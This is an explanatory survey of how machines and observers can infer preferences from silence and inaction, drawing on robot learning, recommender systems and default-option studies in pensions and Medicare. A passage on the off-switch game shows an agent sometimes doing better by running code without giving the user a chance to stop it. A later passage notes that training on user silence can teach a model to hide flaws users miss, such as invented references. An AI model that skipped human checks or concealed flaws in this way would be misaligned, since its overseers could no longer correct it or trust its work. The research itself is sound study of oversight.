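Physical limits can also be mistaken for rules. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine cannot. Their method treats both as constraints. This makes no difference for the same car, but a robot with a more powerful car should keep to the speed limit and need not copy the slow acceleration. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) studies skilled people whose controls force them to move a robot slowly and in separate stages. The goal is to find faster ways to do the task instead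 of treating the slow movements as a requirement. An action would also be missing from the demonstrations if the person never noticed it was an option.

Like RLSP, the likelihood formula can count one habit as many separate decisions. If the gardener chose her route once and then kept to it, the ratio is 1/0.7, or about 1.4, instead of 35. Single trips by sixteen volunteers are better evidence than sixteen trips by one person, unless the volunteers learned the route from each other.

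The observer can also choose more informative tasks. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that picks starting points and goals for new demonstrations to reduce uncertainty about the constraint. In the garden, the observer might ask for a tool that lies directly across the lawn, a trip on which an unconstrained person would cross 95% of the time. A single detour would then be 20 times as likely under a ban as under free choice. On a dry day, the detour would also be evidence against the wet-shoes explanation.

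## Silence from trainers, supervisors and users

A person's silence about a machine's action may or may not signal approval, depending partly on how that person usually gives feedback. A dog trainer who gives treats but never scolds is silent after mistakes, while one who only scolds is silent after successes. Silence may also mean only that the person did not notice the action.

### Trainers who praise and trainers who correct

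Suppose a trainer stays silent after 80% of a robot's right actions and 20% of its wrong ones. A single silence then favours "right" by four to one. A trainer who mostly praises might instead stay silent after 20% of right actions and 80% of wrong ones, so the same silence favours "wrong" by four to one. If the robot thinks the two trainers are equally likely, it expects silence half the time whether it is right or wrong, so a silence gives it no information about whether its action was right.

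The robot can work out which trainer it has from actions it already knows to be right. If it takes such an action three times and the trainer says nothing each time, the likelihood ratio in favour of the trainer who mostly corrects is 4³ = 64. If the trainer is then silent after an unfamiliar action, that silence favours the action being right by about 3.8 to one.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built this reasoning into a learning algorithm. In their model, the trainer first judges whether the action was right, and she misjudges it with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ₊ if she thinks it was right and μ₋ if she thinks it was wrong. Otherwise she praises or punishes. This gives

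P(silence | right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

If μ₊ is 0.9, μ₋ is 0.1 and the trainer never misjudges an action, silence is nine times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. If she misjudges 5% of actions, the probabilities of silence become 0.86 and 0.14, and the ratio falls to about six. Loftin and colleagues used the explicit feedback to estimate error rates of 8.5% among volunteers and 3.4% in one group of paid workers.

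The participants taught a cartoon animal, robot or arrow to run towards objects that appeared at the edges of a screen. Some of the volunteers came from online dog-training groups. The table counts training sessions by how the trainer usually responded.

| Trainer's habit | Volunteers | Paid online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Praised right actions and punished wrong ones | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Praised right actions, seldom punished | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
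| Punished wrong actions, seldom praised | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Seldom did either | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Only ten of these 746 sessions had a trainer who mostly punished, the habit that makes silence a clear sign of approval. A robot that treated silence as approval would have misread many of the volunteers. But the volunteers were teaching a beginner, and someone overseeing a machine that already works may behave differently.

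Loftin and colleagues compared two versions of their algorithm with volunteers. The first assumed that silence was equally common after right and wrong actions, and so ignored it. The second estimated each trainer's habits, and learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the first. The advantage appeared only late in training, because the algorithm first needed enough explicit feedback to work out the trainer's habits. It would probably be smaller with the paid workers, who mostly responded to both right and wrong actions.

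In simulations, a wrong assumption about the trainer was worse than no assumption. When the trainer mostly praised, a learner that knew this took 65 steps on average to identify the right behaviour, and a learner that had to infer it took 69. A learner that ignored silence took 153. A learner that assumed the trainer mostly punished usually failed to identify the behaviour, because it took the silence after each mistake as approval.

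Interpreting silence can also save the trainer effort. When the simulated trainer mostly punished, the learner that inferred her habits needed fewer explicit responses than the one that ignored silence (about 15 versus 37).

### Praise that fades

A trainer's habits can change as the learner improves. In the first volunteer study by Loftin and colleagues, the trainer's dominant habit changed between the first and second halves of about 15% of sessions. Most often, a trainer who had only praised began to punish mistakes as well. One participant ignored the dog's mistakes throughout, but praised every right action at first and only some, at random, once the dog had improved.

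*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes gradually reducing praise for a good action as the learner adopts it, which spares the trainer from praising it forever. But suppose a trainer is at first silent after 20% of right actions and 80% of wrong ones, and later after 90% of right actions and still 80% of wrong ones. Silence then changes from four-to-one evidence of a mistake to very weak evidence of success. A learner that still treats silence as four-to-one evidence of a mistake will begin to abandon actions it has already mastered.

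Treating silence as a reward of zero causes a milder form of the same problem. If praise counts as 1, an action that is praised once and met with silence four times averages 0.2, even though the trainer may have been silent because she was satisfied.

Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people praise and punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. Silence might therefore mean that the robot did about as well as the trainer expected, and trainers expect more of a robot that has improved. But their formula for this kind of feedback lets the person choose only between reward and punishment, so it would need a third option to cover silence.

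### Supervisors who leave the robot in control

A supervisor is usually silent and steps in only when something goes wrong. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues studied this in *Learning from Interventions*, using a robot car and a human driver who could take over. They assume that the driver leaves the car alone as long as she considers its actions good enough for the situation, even if she would have driven differently. Otherwise, she takes over, steers the car back to safety and returns control.

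Their algorithm learns a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, where lower is better. With a fixed threshold B, the driver's behaviour implies three inequalities:

- While she leaves the car in control, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- Just before she takes over, Q(s, a) > B.
- While she is driving, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ the car could take.

The algorithm looks for costs that satisfy these inequalities as closely as possible. Suppose B is 0, and the driver says nothing whether the car keeps to the middle of a corridor or runs closer to the wall. Costs of −5 for the middle and −1 for the wall would satisfy the first inequality, but so would the reverse. Her silence shows that both are acceptable, but not which she prefers. Only her own driving gives the algorithm a direct comparison between actions.

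The second inequality depends on deciding when the car started driving badly. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps before each takeover as bad because the car planned 15 steps ahead, or about three metres. They treated all earlier steps as approved.

In simulation, this method learned more than three alternatives did from the same number of expert actions. One alternative learned only from the takeovers, not from silence, but was otherwise essentially the same method, so the difference between the two is a fair measure of what silence added.

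The results on a real one-tenth-scale car were more mixed. To turn right without collisions, the method that used silence needed 311 samples of expert driving and 1,120 samples in all. The method that ignored silence needed only 223 expert samples and 560 in all, but its steering was 1.6 times as jerky. It swerved because it had learned from a person repeatedly rescuing a car, whereas silence gave the other method examples of ordinary, smooth driving. These figures come from one kind of turn and one human expert, whom the researchers had told to step in as consistently as possible.

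Spencer and colleagues also varied the simulated expert's threshold for stepping in. An expert who stepped in too readily had to drive more than necessary, while one who hardly ever stepped in taught the car little, because the expert stayed silent even when it drove badly.

The inequalities also assume that the supervisor is watching. If she looks away while the car heads for a wall, the algorithm records Q ≤ B for an action she would have stopped. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that supervising still requires alertness and planned to study less consistent people.

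### Leaving the machine switched on

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot has reason to let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain whether she would like the result of the one action it is considering. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

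A rational person who knows what the action is worth to her lets it go ahead only if it is good for her, so her leaving the robot on is conclusive evidence that the action is good. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 7 − 3 = 4, and switching itself off has a value of 0. Waiting for her decision has an expected value of 7, because she will stop the action if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the other options and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

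But people make mistakes. If she chooses correctly with probability p, waiting is worth 7p − 3(1 − p), which is above 4 only if p is above 0.7. In this example, the robot should wait only if her judgement is more reliable than its own 70% guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

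If the person always leaves the robot on, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting immediately. The robot learns nothing from her silence and gains nothing by giving her the chance to object.

A robot can also wait too often. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is very unsure what the person wants has a strong reason to keep asking, which makes it too inefficient to be useful.

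### When the person cannot see what the machine sees

Someone who knows what she wants can still leave a machine running by mistake if she does not know what it is about to do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants an AI agent to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The agent has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

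| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the agent always waits for her decision. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she should stop it. If she has version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she should let it run. She therefore lets it run in two of the four cases, and the code fails in one of them. Her permission is correct only half the time, even though she wants the right thing and reasons perfectly. The average result across all four cases is 1.

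They do better if the agent runs the version 1.0 code without asking and waits only when it has the version 2.0 code. The average rises to 1.75. Her permission is now always correct, because the agent asks only when what she knows is enough to decide correctly. But the agent sometimes runs failing code without giving her a chance to stop it.

If the agent could tell her which code it had, she could make the right choice in all four cases, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the machine can communicate everything it has observed, it can leave every decision to the person without any loss. They also show that, short of full communication, giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make it best for the machine to wait less often. Their results assume that asking has no drawback, which is seldom true when the user is busy.

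In this example, the user at least knows she has a decision to make. Someone who has not yet discovered that an agent deleted one of her files is silent because she does not know there is anything to object to.

### Programmes nobody watched

A recommender system, which suggests things to watch or buy, gets no response from most people about most items. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky used four weeks of records from about 300,000 television boxes. About 17,000 programmes aired in that time, and the average box was tuned to only about 0.6% of them. Someone who did not watch a programme may have disliked it, but they may also have been out, watching something else, or unaware of it.

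Hu and colleagues could not simply discard the unwatched programmes, because the remaining data would contain almost nothing but likes. They instead gave each pair a preference p, which is 1 if the person watched any of the programme and 0 if not, and a confidence c. In the simplest version,

c = 1 + αr

where r is the number of times the person watched the programme and α is 40. An unwatched programme has a confidence of 1 and one watched once in full has a confidence of 41. The system then chooses its predictions to minimise the sum of c × (p − prediction)². A given error about a programme someone watched therefore counts 41 times as much as the same error about one they did not.

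Hu and colleagues tested the system by ranking all the programmes for each user and checking where the ones the user watched the following week appeared in the list. They left out programmes the user had already seen. On average, the watched programmes were 8.6% of the way down the list. The figure was 10.5% without the confidence weights, 16.5% for a list ordered by popularity, and would be 50% for a random order.

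Someone who chose one programme and left the channel unchanged may have slept through the next four, so Hu and colleagues also gave less weight to each successive programme after a channel change. The third programme got half its usual weight, and the fifth about 2%. This correction for inertia relies on knowing when the person last made a choice.

The system still gave every unwatched programme the same confidence level, which made the calculation much faster. Hu and colleagues noted that a programme on an obscure channel might deserve a different level from one that aired at the same time as a favourite.

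### Items nobody saw

Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, estimate whether each person saw each item. If μ is the probability that someone saw an item and q is the probability that they would click on it after seeing it, then

P(seen | no click) = μ(1 − q) ÷ [μ(1 − q) + (1 − μ)]

Their own version uses a bell curve around the predicted preference instead of 1 − q. To use the simpler 1 − q form as an example, say a person sees an item with probability 0.1 and clicks half the time when she sees it. If she doesn't click, the probability that she saw it is 0.05/0.95, or about 5%.

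The missing click is therefore poor evidence of what she likes. Suppose people who like such an item click on it 50% of the time when they see it, and people who do not like it click 5% of the time. If each person has a 10% chance of seeing the item, the probability of no click is 0.995 for those who do not like it and 0.95 for those who do, a ratio of 1.05. If everyone had seen it, the probabilities would be 0.95 and 0.50, a ratio of 1.9.

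Liang and colleagues estimate μ from an item's popularity or from other information, such as its location. A New Yorker who has never eaten at a certain restaurant in New York may well have decided against it, but if she has never eaten at one in Las Vegas, that shows very little, since she has probably never been near it.

The more strongly the model predicts that someone would like an item she has not chosen, the higher the probability it assigns to her not having seen it. In one example from the data, a listener had not played either of the two most popular songs. The model inferred that she had probably not come across "Dog Days Are Over" by Florence and the Machine, because she often listened to that band. It inferred that she had probably heard the other song, by Katy Perry, and did not like it.

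This is sensible for finding new recommendations, but it can also treat a real rejection as a lack of exposure. If a fan has heard one of her favourite band's songs and hates it, the model treats her like a fan who has never heard it, so it may keep recommending the song. A record of what the service had played to her would help distinguish the two cases.

The gains over the method of Hu and colleagues were small. Liang and colleagues hid some of each person's choices and measured how well each method placed them among its top 20 suggestions. The score rose from 0.195 to 0.201 for songs, from 0.128 to 0.139 for bookmarked research papers and from 0.143 to 0.147 for clicks on papers. It fell from 0.122 to 0.118 for visits to places, though adding the places' locations improved on the simpler exposure model. The test uses only the items people chose, so it can't show whether the model was right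 about which other items they had seen.

*Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) finds that even with the right exposure probabilities, the model's estimates remain biased when people are more likely to see some items than others.

### Drafts nobody edited

A user who says nothing about an AI assistant's answer may be satisfied with it. She may also have left it unread, missed a mistake, or thought the mistake not worth mentioning. Suppose she reads half of the assistant's long answers, notices 40% of the faults in those she reads, and complains about a quarter of the faults she notices. She then complains about only 5% of faulty answers. If she is silent after 99% of sound answers, her silence is weak evidence that an answer is sound, because it is only 1.04 times as likely after a sound answer as after a faulty one (0.99/0.95).

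An email that she sends under her own name without editing is better evidence, because she has more reason to read it. If she reads 95% of drafts before sending them, notices 70% of the faults in those she reads and corrects 90% of the faults she notices, she leaves about 40% of faulty drafts unchanged. She may also reword good drafts to suit her taste, so suppose she leaves 70% of these unchanged. A good draft is then 1.75 times as likely as a faulty one to be sent unedited.

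Silence counts against a suggestion when the user has to act to accept it. Suppose a user notices half of the phrases an assistant suggests, and accepts 60% of the useful ones she notices and 5% of the useless ones. She then ignores 70% of all useful phrases and 97.5% of all useless ones, so she is about 1.4 times as likely to ignore a useless phrase as a useful one. These figures are illustrative guesses, but they show why an assistant should not give every kind of silence the same weight.

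Training an assistant on silence would also favour faults that users miss. If users notice most spelling mistakes but few invented references, a model that learns to avoid complaints will improve its spelling and may go on inventing references. Garber and colleagues cite related research on how training with human feedback can lead a model to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws, when the people giving feedback cannot see everything that matters.

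People also react without complaining outright, such as by rephrasing a question. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) trains models on feedback that occurs naturally in their interactions with people, without anyone labelling the data. This worked in long-term deployments with real users. But the researchers designed the task to show a strong, measurable effect without a very large amount of data, so the signal may be harder to use in ordinary conversations.

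*Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) investigates how robots can combine explicit feedback with non-verbal behaviour. For example, if a robot hands a cook the flour too early, she may sigh and push the bag aside without pressing a button marked "bad job". A robot that records only button presses would count this as silence.

Detecting such reactions also makes the remaining silences more informative. Suppose users complain about 5% of poor answers, but complain, rephrase or show annoyance after 60% of poor answers and 5% of good ones. If an assistant can detect all these reactions, silence is about 2.4 times as likely after a good answer as after a poor one (0.95/0.40).

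## Evidence from default options on how much inaction is inertia

The probabilities in the unedited email example were guesses, but default options let researchers measure how often people do nothing about an arrangement they would not have chosen. A default is the option a person gets by making no choice. Sometimes an employer or a government changes the default and leaves the same options open. If people who do nothing are content, this should make little difference, because anyone who dislikes the new default will switch. If most people end up with the new default, their earlier inaction was poor evidence of what they wanted.

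Suppose 80% of people end up with an option when it is the default, and 50% when they have to ask for it. If nobody deliberately goes against a default, then 50% take the option either way, 20% refuse it either way and 30% keep whichever default they are given. So of the people who have the option when it is the default, 50/80, or 63%, would have asked for it.

### Joining a pension plan by doing nothing

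The best-known case is a large American company that changed its 401(k), a workplace retirement account, in April 1998. Before the change, employees had to sign up. Afterwards, the company enrolled all new hires and paid 3% of their salary into a low-risk fund unless they opted out or chose something else. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) compared people hired in the year before the change with people hired in the year after. Participation was 49% in the earlier group and 86% in the later one, although the later group had spent less time at the company.

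On these figures, 14% of employees stay out even when the company enrols them, and another 37% stay out only when they have to sign up themselves. Preference therefore explains about 27% (14/51) of the non-participation under the old rule, and the remaining non-participants would have been in the plan if the company had enrolled them.

The contribution rates are even less informative about what people wanted. About three quarters of the automatically enrolled participants were contributing exactly 3%, the default rate, compared with about one in eight earlier participants. An observer who treated the 3% rate as a considered choice would be wrong about most of the automatically enrolled participants. Most earlier participants had chosen higher rates, so the default probably also led some people to save less than they otherwise would have.

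Some employees who had not signed up for a retirement plan were only slow to do so. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, an overview from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that without automatic enrolment, about 55% of employees had joined after two months in the job and about 80% after twenty. So more than half of those still outside the plan at two months seem to have joined later.

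Default effects can also shrink over time. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied 401(k) plans over longer periods and allowed for people changing jobs and withdrawing their savings when they left. In nine plans, they estimate that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by 0.6% of income. Earlier work put the figure at 2.2%, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*. Raising contributions automatically each year adds only another 0.3%, partly because many people opt out. Just 40% of employees with this default accepted the first increase.

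This does not mean that the original inaction was a preference. An employee who leaves the company loses its default whether or not she liked it, and one who cashes out her account may need the money. But the refusals show that people reject some defaults in large numbers. When most people decline an increase, accepting it is better evidence of what someone wants than when nearly everyone accepts.

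### What employees lost by keeping their health plan

In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, Handel (2013) studied health insurance at a large employer. The employer changed its range of plans and made every employee choose one. In later years, employees who did nothing kept the same plan, even though premiums changed sharply. New employees had no existing plan to keep, so their choices show what people wanted at the new prices.

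In a summary for the London School of Economics, *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014), Handel compares people who joined in the year premiums rose with people who had joined a year earlier, about 1,500 in each group. The groups were almost identical demographically. The newcomers were much less likely to choose comprehensive cover, which had become more expensive, while many of those who had joined a year earlier already had it and kept it.

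Handel used a model that also accounted for health risks and attitudes to risk, and estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year. This figure doesn't directly measure how many employees were content with their plans. However, the price changes left some employees in a plan that was worse for them than another one whatever their medical bills turned out to be. Most of them stayed in it, and preference explains almost none of that inaction.

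Employees may have disliked switching plans so much that they would have paid about $2,032 to avoid it. Or they may never have considered switching, in which case the figure is only what not looking cost them. We can't tell which is true from Handel's setting, because employees ended up in the same plan either way.

### Drug plans that nobody chose

*The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) examines defaults in Medicare Part D, the American programme that insures older people for prescription drugs. When someone on a low income joins, the government picks a plan at random from those that are free to her. She can choose another before it starts or switch in any later month. For these people, the plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover. In New York in 2009, for example, six of the nine free plans covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor.

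Only 16% of new members chose a plan before their cover began, and the other 84% got a randomly assigned one. After five years, 55% had still never made an active choice.

Some people must have been randomly assigned their favourite plan. With N free plans, the probability of this is 1/N, and most people had at least five, so their probability was at most 20%. Preference for the assigned plan could then explain at most 20 of the 84 percentage points at the start, or 24% of the inaction, and at most 20 of the 55 points after five years, or 36%. Inaction over five years is therefore potentially better evidence of preference than inaction at the start, because dissatisfied people have had more chances to leave. In a region with only two free plans, preference could explain up to 50 of the 55 points, so this calculation would rule out very little.

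This limit also leaves out people who have no favourite plan. If every plan covers someone's drugs, she loses nothing by staying, so her inaction is neither a mistake nor a sign that she prefers her plan to the others. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues needed to study people who could be worse off by staying to find out how much of the inaction was harmless.

A plan stays free only if its premium is no higher than a subsidy, which the government calculates after insurers submit their prices. If the premium is higher, the government moves the people it had assigned to that plan to another random plan unless they object. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues first looked at the effect of this change in default by comparing people whose plans were just below the cutoff with people whose plans were just above it. Fewer than 1% changed plans when the default was to stay, and about 97% did when the default was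 to move.

If inaction showed preference, nearly everyone below the cutoff wanted to stay and nearly everyone above it wanted to leave, even though the two groups were otherwise similar. The trouble of switching can't explain why people stayed either. Anyone avoiding a switch should have objected to the move, but hardly anyone did, and only 0.5% of the people the government moved went back within the year.

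Price explains part of the difference, because staying in a plan above the cutoff cost a few dollars a month. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues checked this using people who had chosen the same plans themselves and whose default was still to stay. Switching among them rose by about 20 percentage points at the cutoff. If the two groups were equally sensitive to price, price accounts for at most about a quarter of the effect.

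### Inaction when the stakes are high

The new plans often covered fewer of the drugs people were taking. Spending on drugs fell by 12.6% among people whose randomly assigned plan was in the worst-fitting fifth of those available, and by 4.3% among the others. Yet people with the worst-fitting plans were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to make an active choice than people with the best-fitting ones.

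The result was similar for the tenth of people whose options differed most. Among them, those with the worst-fitting plans lost about $1,112 of drugs a year, while those with the best-fitting plans lost essentially nothing. Yet only 7.6% of those with the worst-fitting plans made an active choice, compared with 3.4% of those with the best-fitting plans.

These figures give a likelihood ratio from real behaviour. People did nothing 96.6% of the time when the plan suited them and 92.4% of the time when it suited them very badly, so inaction is evidence for a good plan by a ratio of 1.05 to 1. An observer who began at even odds would end up 51% confident that the plan was a good one. Making a choice is stronger evidence, favouring a bad plan by 2.2 to 1. The uncut hedge that needed a contractor gave almost the same ratio as inaction does here, but the obstacle there was obvious, whereas here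 a person could return to a plan she already knew for a few dollars a month.

Boltzmann rationality fits these people's behavior badly, because their mistakes stayed common even when the stakes were high. If we fit the formula to the two percentages and count each dollar of drugs as a dollar of value, a plan would have to cost someone about $4,400 a year to give her an even chance of acting. A learner that assumed people were much more responsive than this would infer, when they stayed in a harmful plan, that they had some strong reason to want it.

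Brot-Goldberg and colleagues considered two explanations. One is friction, where people act if the benefit exceeds the cost of finding out and making a choice. To fit the data, 3.4% of people would need no such cost, 4.2% a cost between $0 and $1,040, and 92.4% a cost above $1,040. The researchers find this implausible but can't rule it out. Smaller costs would be enough if people value their drugs at less than the price. The other is that attention depends on things unrelated to the stakes, such as memory or a chance reminder.

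To test these explanations, they studied people who faced a random default more than once because their plans closed. If each person always found choosing equally burdensome, about 4.3% should have chosen on some occasions and not others, but 26.5% did. In a simple model of these choices, lasting differences between people explained a third of the variation in attention, and temporary changes in the same person explained two thirds.

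Brot-Goldberg and colleagues conclude that most of this inaction is inattention, and that people start paying attention now and then for reasons unrelated to how much a choice matters. This is probably right, though a similar pattern could appear if the effort of choosing varied over time. A woman caring for a sick husband may find the paperwork impossible one autumn and easy the next. The people in the study were also over 65 and poor enough to qualify for extra help, so the figures may not apply to an office worker with a pension form.

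### How much default effects vary

Medicare is an extreme case. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 27 percentage points, compared with 37 points in the pension study and a far larger change at the Medicare cutoff.

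Results vary widely around the average. Defaults had a clear positive effect in 46 of the 58 sets of results, no clear effect in ten and a negative effect in two. Chance accounts for only about 2% of the variation between results, so most of it reflects real differences between the situations. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and tended to be smaller for environmental choices, perhaps because people hold firmer views about the environment. An observer therefore can't discount every accepted default by the same amount when inferring what people prefer.

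Time to think also matters. In four experiments reported in *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) found that a default favouring the desired action had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. This is compatible with Medicare members doing nothing for five years, because the people in the experiments were already looking at the decision, while a Medicare member could go five years without thinking about drug plans.

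### Accepting a default as taking advice

A person may also accept a default on purpose, because she takes it as a recommendation. An employee who knows little about pensions might suppose that her employer set the contribution rate at 3% after some thought, and that working out a better one would take her a weekend. Accepting the default is sensible if the employer knows more than she does and wants her to do well.

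Jachimowicz and colleagues found some support for this. They had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's default came across as a recommendation, how far it seemed to be the existing arrangement, and how much easier it was to accept than to refuse. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like recommendations or like the existing arrangement, but ease made no clear difference. The researchers also cite work in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them.

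The finding about ease is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because few of the studies varied effort much. Effort can vary a great deal outside the laboratory. Chile, for example, once let people refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement. The coders were also judging what a default probably conveyed, since most of the studies had not asked the participants.

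If the employee took the default as advice, her staying at 3% is evidence that she trusts her employer, and only indirectly that 3% suits her. She would have accepted a 6% default just as readily. Someone acting on her behalf should therefore not defend 3% as her preference or assume she was careless. If the employer set the rate badly, she would presumably want to know.

Trust is a less convincing explanation for the Medicare results. Members' default plans were assigned at random, so they weren't advice, although some members may not have realised this. Even those who took the plan for advice had reason to doubt it once a pharmacist told them that it didn't cover their prescription, but very few of them changed plans.

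### Broccoli, chocolate and explaining away

People who watch others accept defaults seem to partly allow for this. In earlier experiments, observers inferred a stronger preference for salad when someone switched to it than when it came with the meal by default. Liu, McKenzie and Schachner (2025), in *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, tested whether observers do this because the default offers another reason for the choice.

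In one study, 120 American adults saw pictures of schoolchildren choosing between a bowl of broccoli and a bowl of chocolate. A star marked the snack that the parents thought was a good choice, but every child was free to take either. One child took the starred snack and another took the unstarred one. The participants then rated each child's preference from 1 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 4 (likes chocolate a lot more).

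| Snack the child took | Parents had starred it | Parents had starred the other snack |
|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| Chocolate | 3.87 | 3.84 |

Participants thought that a child who took broccoli against her parents' suggestion liked it much more than one who took it with their approval. For chocolate, the parents' suggestion made no significant difference.

Liu and colleagues call this explaining away. When an event has two possible causes, learning that one was present makes the other less likely. Wet grass suggests rain, but much less strongly if the sprinkler was on. A child may eat broccoli because she likes it or because her parents recommended it, so their recommendation weakens the evidence that she likes it. If they recommended chocolate and she took broccoli anyway, almost the only explanation left is that she likes broccoli.

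Some invented numbers illustrate the reasoning. Suppose one child in five prefers broccoli and the rest prefer chocolate. When broccoli has the star, 95% of the children who prefer broccoli take it, and so do 30% of those who prefer chocolate. The probability that a child who takes broccoli prefers it is then 0.19/(0.19 + 0.24), or 44%. When chocolate has the star, 80% of the children who prefer broccoli still take broccoli, but only 3% of those who prefer chocolate do, so the probability rises to 87%.

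With the same figures, a child who takes chocolate prefers it with probability 95% if it has the star and 98% if it doesn't. Liu and colleagues attribute the lack of a difference to the fact that a recommendation to eat chocolate only permits what the child already wanted, so it doesn't compete with her preference as an explanation. The example suggests that a simpler reason may also contribute, since observers were already nearly sure that children like chocolate and could learn little from either choice.

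A four-point scale might have hidden a small difference near its top end, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 120 people and a scale from −100 for broccoli to 100 for chocolate. The broccoli ratings were −26 with the star and −70 without it. The chocolate ratings were 86 and 81, well short of the maximum and still close together.

Both experiments are about recommendations more than inertia. Every child had to pick a bowl, so none got the starred snack by doing nothing. Liu and colleagues chose this design so that both choices took equal effort, and they are now testing defaults that take effect automatically. They also report that children aged seven and eight showed the opposite pattern, with a large difference for chocolate and none for broccoli. They suggest that children may not see a parent's recommendation as much of a reason to eat broccoli.

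The adults allowed for the star, but there is no way to check whether they allowed enough, because the children in the pictures had no real preferences. On average, the adults still placed the child who accepted broccoli on the broccoli side of the scale. For the Medicare plans, where the true effect of the default is known, an observer would have to discount acceptance of the default almost completely.

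## Telling contentment from inattention, obstacles and bias

A discontented person changes an arrangement only if she notices that she could, is able to, and finds the gain worth the cost. "Discontented" here means that she would prefer something else if she compared the two, whether or not she ever has. The probability that she acts is a product:

P(acts) = P(notices) × P(able) × P(worth the cost)

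Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so multiplying them gives the share of discontented people who act. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, only 12% act and 88% do nothing. If contented people never act, they are 1/0.88, or about 1.14, times as likely to do nothing as discontented people, so doing nothing is weak evidence of contentment. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, 81% of discontented people act and the ratio rises to about 5.3.

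Inaction is poor evidence of contentment if even one of the conditions for acting is unlikely to be met. If only 30% of people notice a possible change, those who are content are at most 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as likely to do nothing as those who would prefer the change, even when it is free and open to everyone.

The product also shows what keeps people from acting. Of 100 discontented people in the first example, 70 don't notice, 6 notice but can't act, 12 could act but don't think it worthwhile, and 12 act. About 80% of those who do nothing haven't noticed, so a reminder would reach far more of them than removing the obstacle would.

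Waiting longer helps an observer rule out inattention, but not a lasting obstacle. Suppose people have a fresh 30% chance of noticing each year, while their obstacles and costs stay the same. After ten years, 97% have noticed but only 39% have acted, so the ratio is 1.64. The ratio can't rise above 1.67, however long the observer waits.

### People who choose the same option under either default

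An observer can avoid estimating these probabilities if similar people face different defaults. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) rely on "consistent" people, those who would choose the same option under either default.

Suppose 40% of people choose A when B is the default, and 90% choose A when A is the default. By the same reasoning as for the pension plan, 40% would choose A either way and 10% would choose B either way. Half the population is therefore consistent, and 80% of that half prefers A. The other half takes whichever option is the default, so their choices don't show what they want. The share of the whole population that prefers A could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

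The method needs four assumptions:

- The default does not change which option anyone would prefer to end up with.
- The people who face one default are like the people who face the other.
- Anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option.
- Nobody chooses an option only when it is not the default.

Without the fourth assumption, the 80% becomes a minimum for the consistent group, and the range for the whole population widens to between 30% and 100%.

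The third assumption is the most doubtful, because the same mistake can affect people under both defaults. Goldin and Reck give the example of employees who stay out of a pension plan only because they give too much weight to the present. If they would stay out under either default, the method counts staying out as their preference. It would also misclassify an employee whose debts leave her nothing to save.

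Goldin and Reck applied the method to the American company that switched to automatic pension enrolment. They estimate that 63% of employees were consistent and that 78% of these preferred to join. The estimate for the others depends on why they followed the default. If they wanted the same things as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, 71% of them preferred to join. If people go against a default only when enough is at stake for them, the figure is 56%. Most of the workforce preferred to join under either assumption (75% or 69%), but the difference between 71% and 56% comes entirely from the assumptions.

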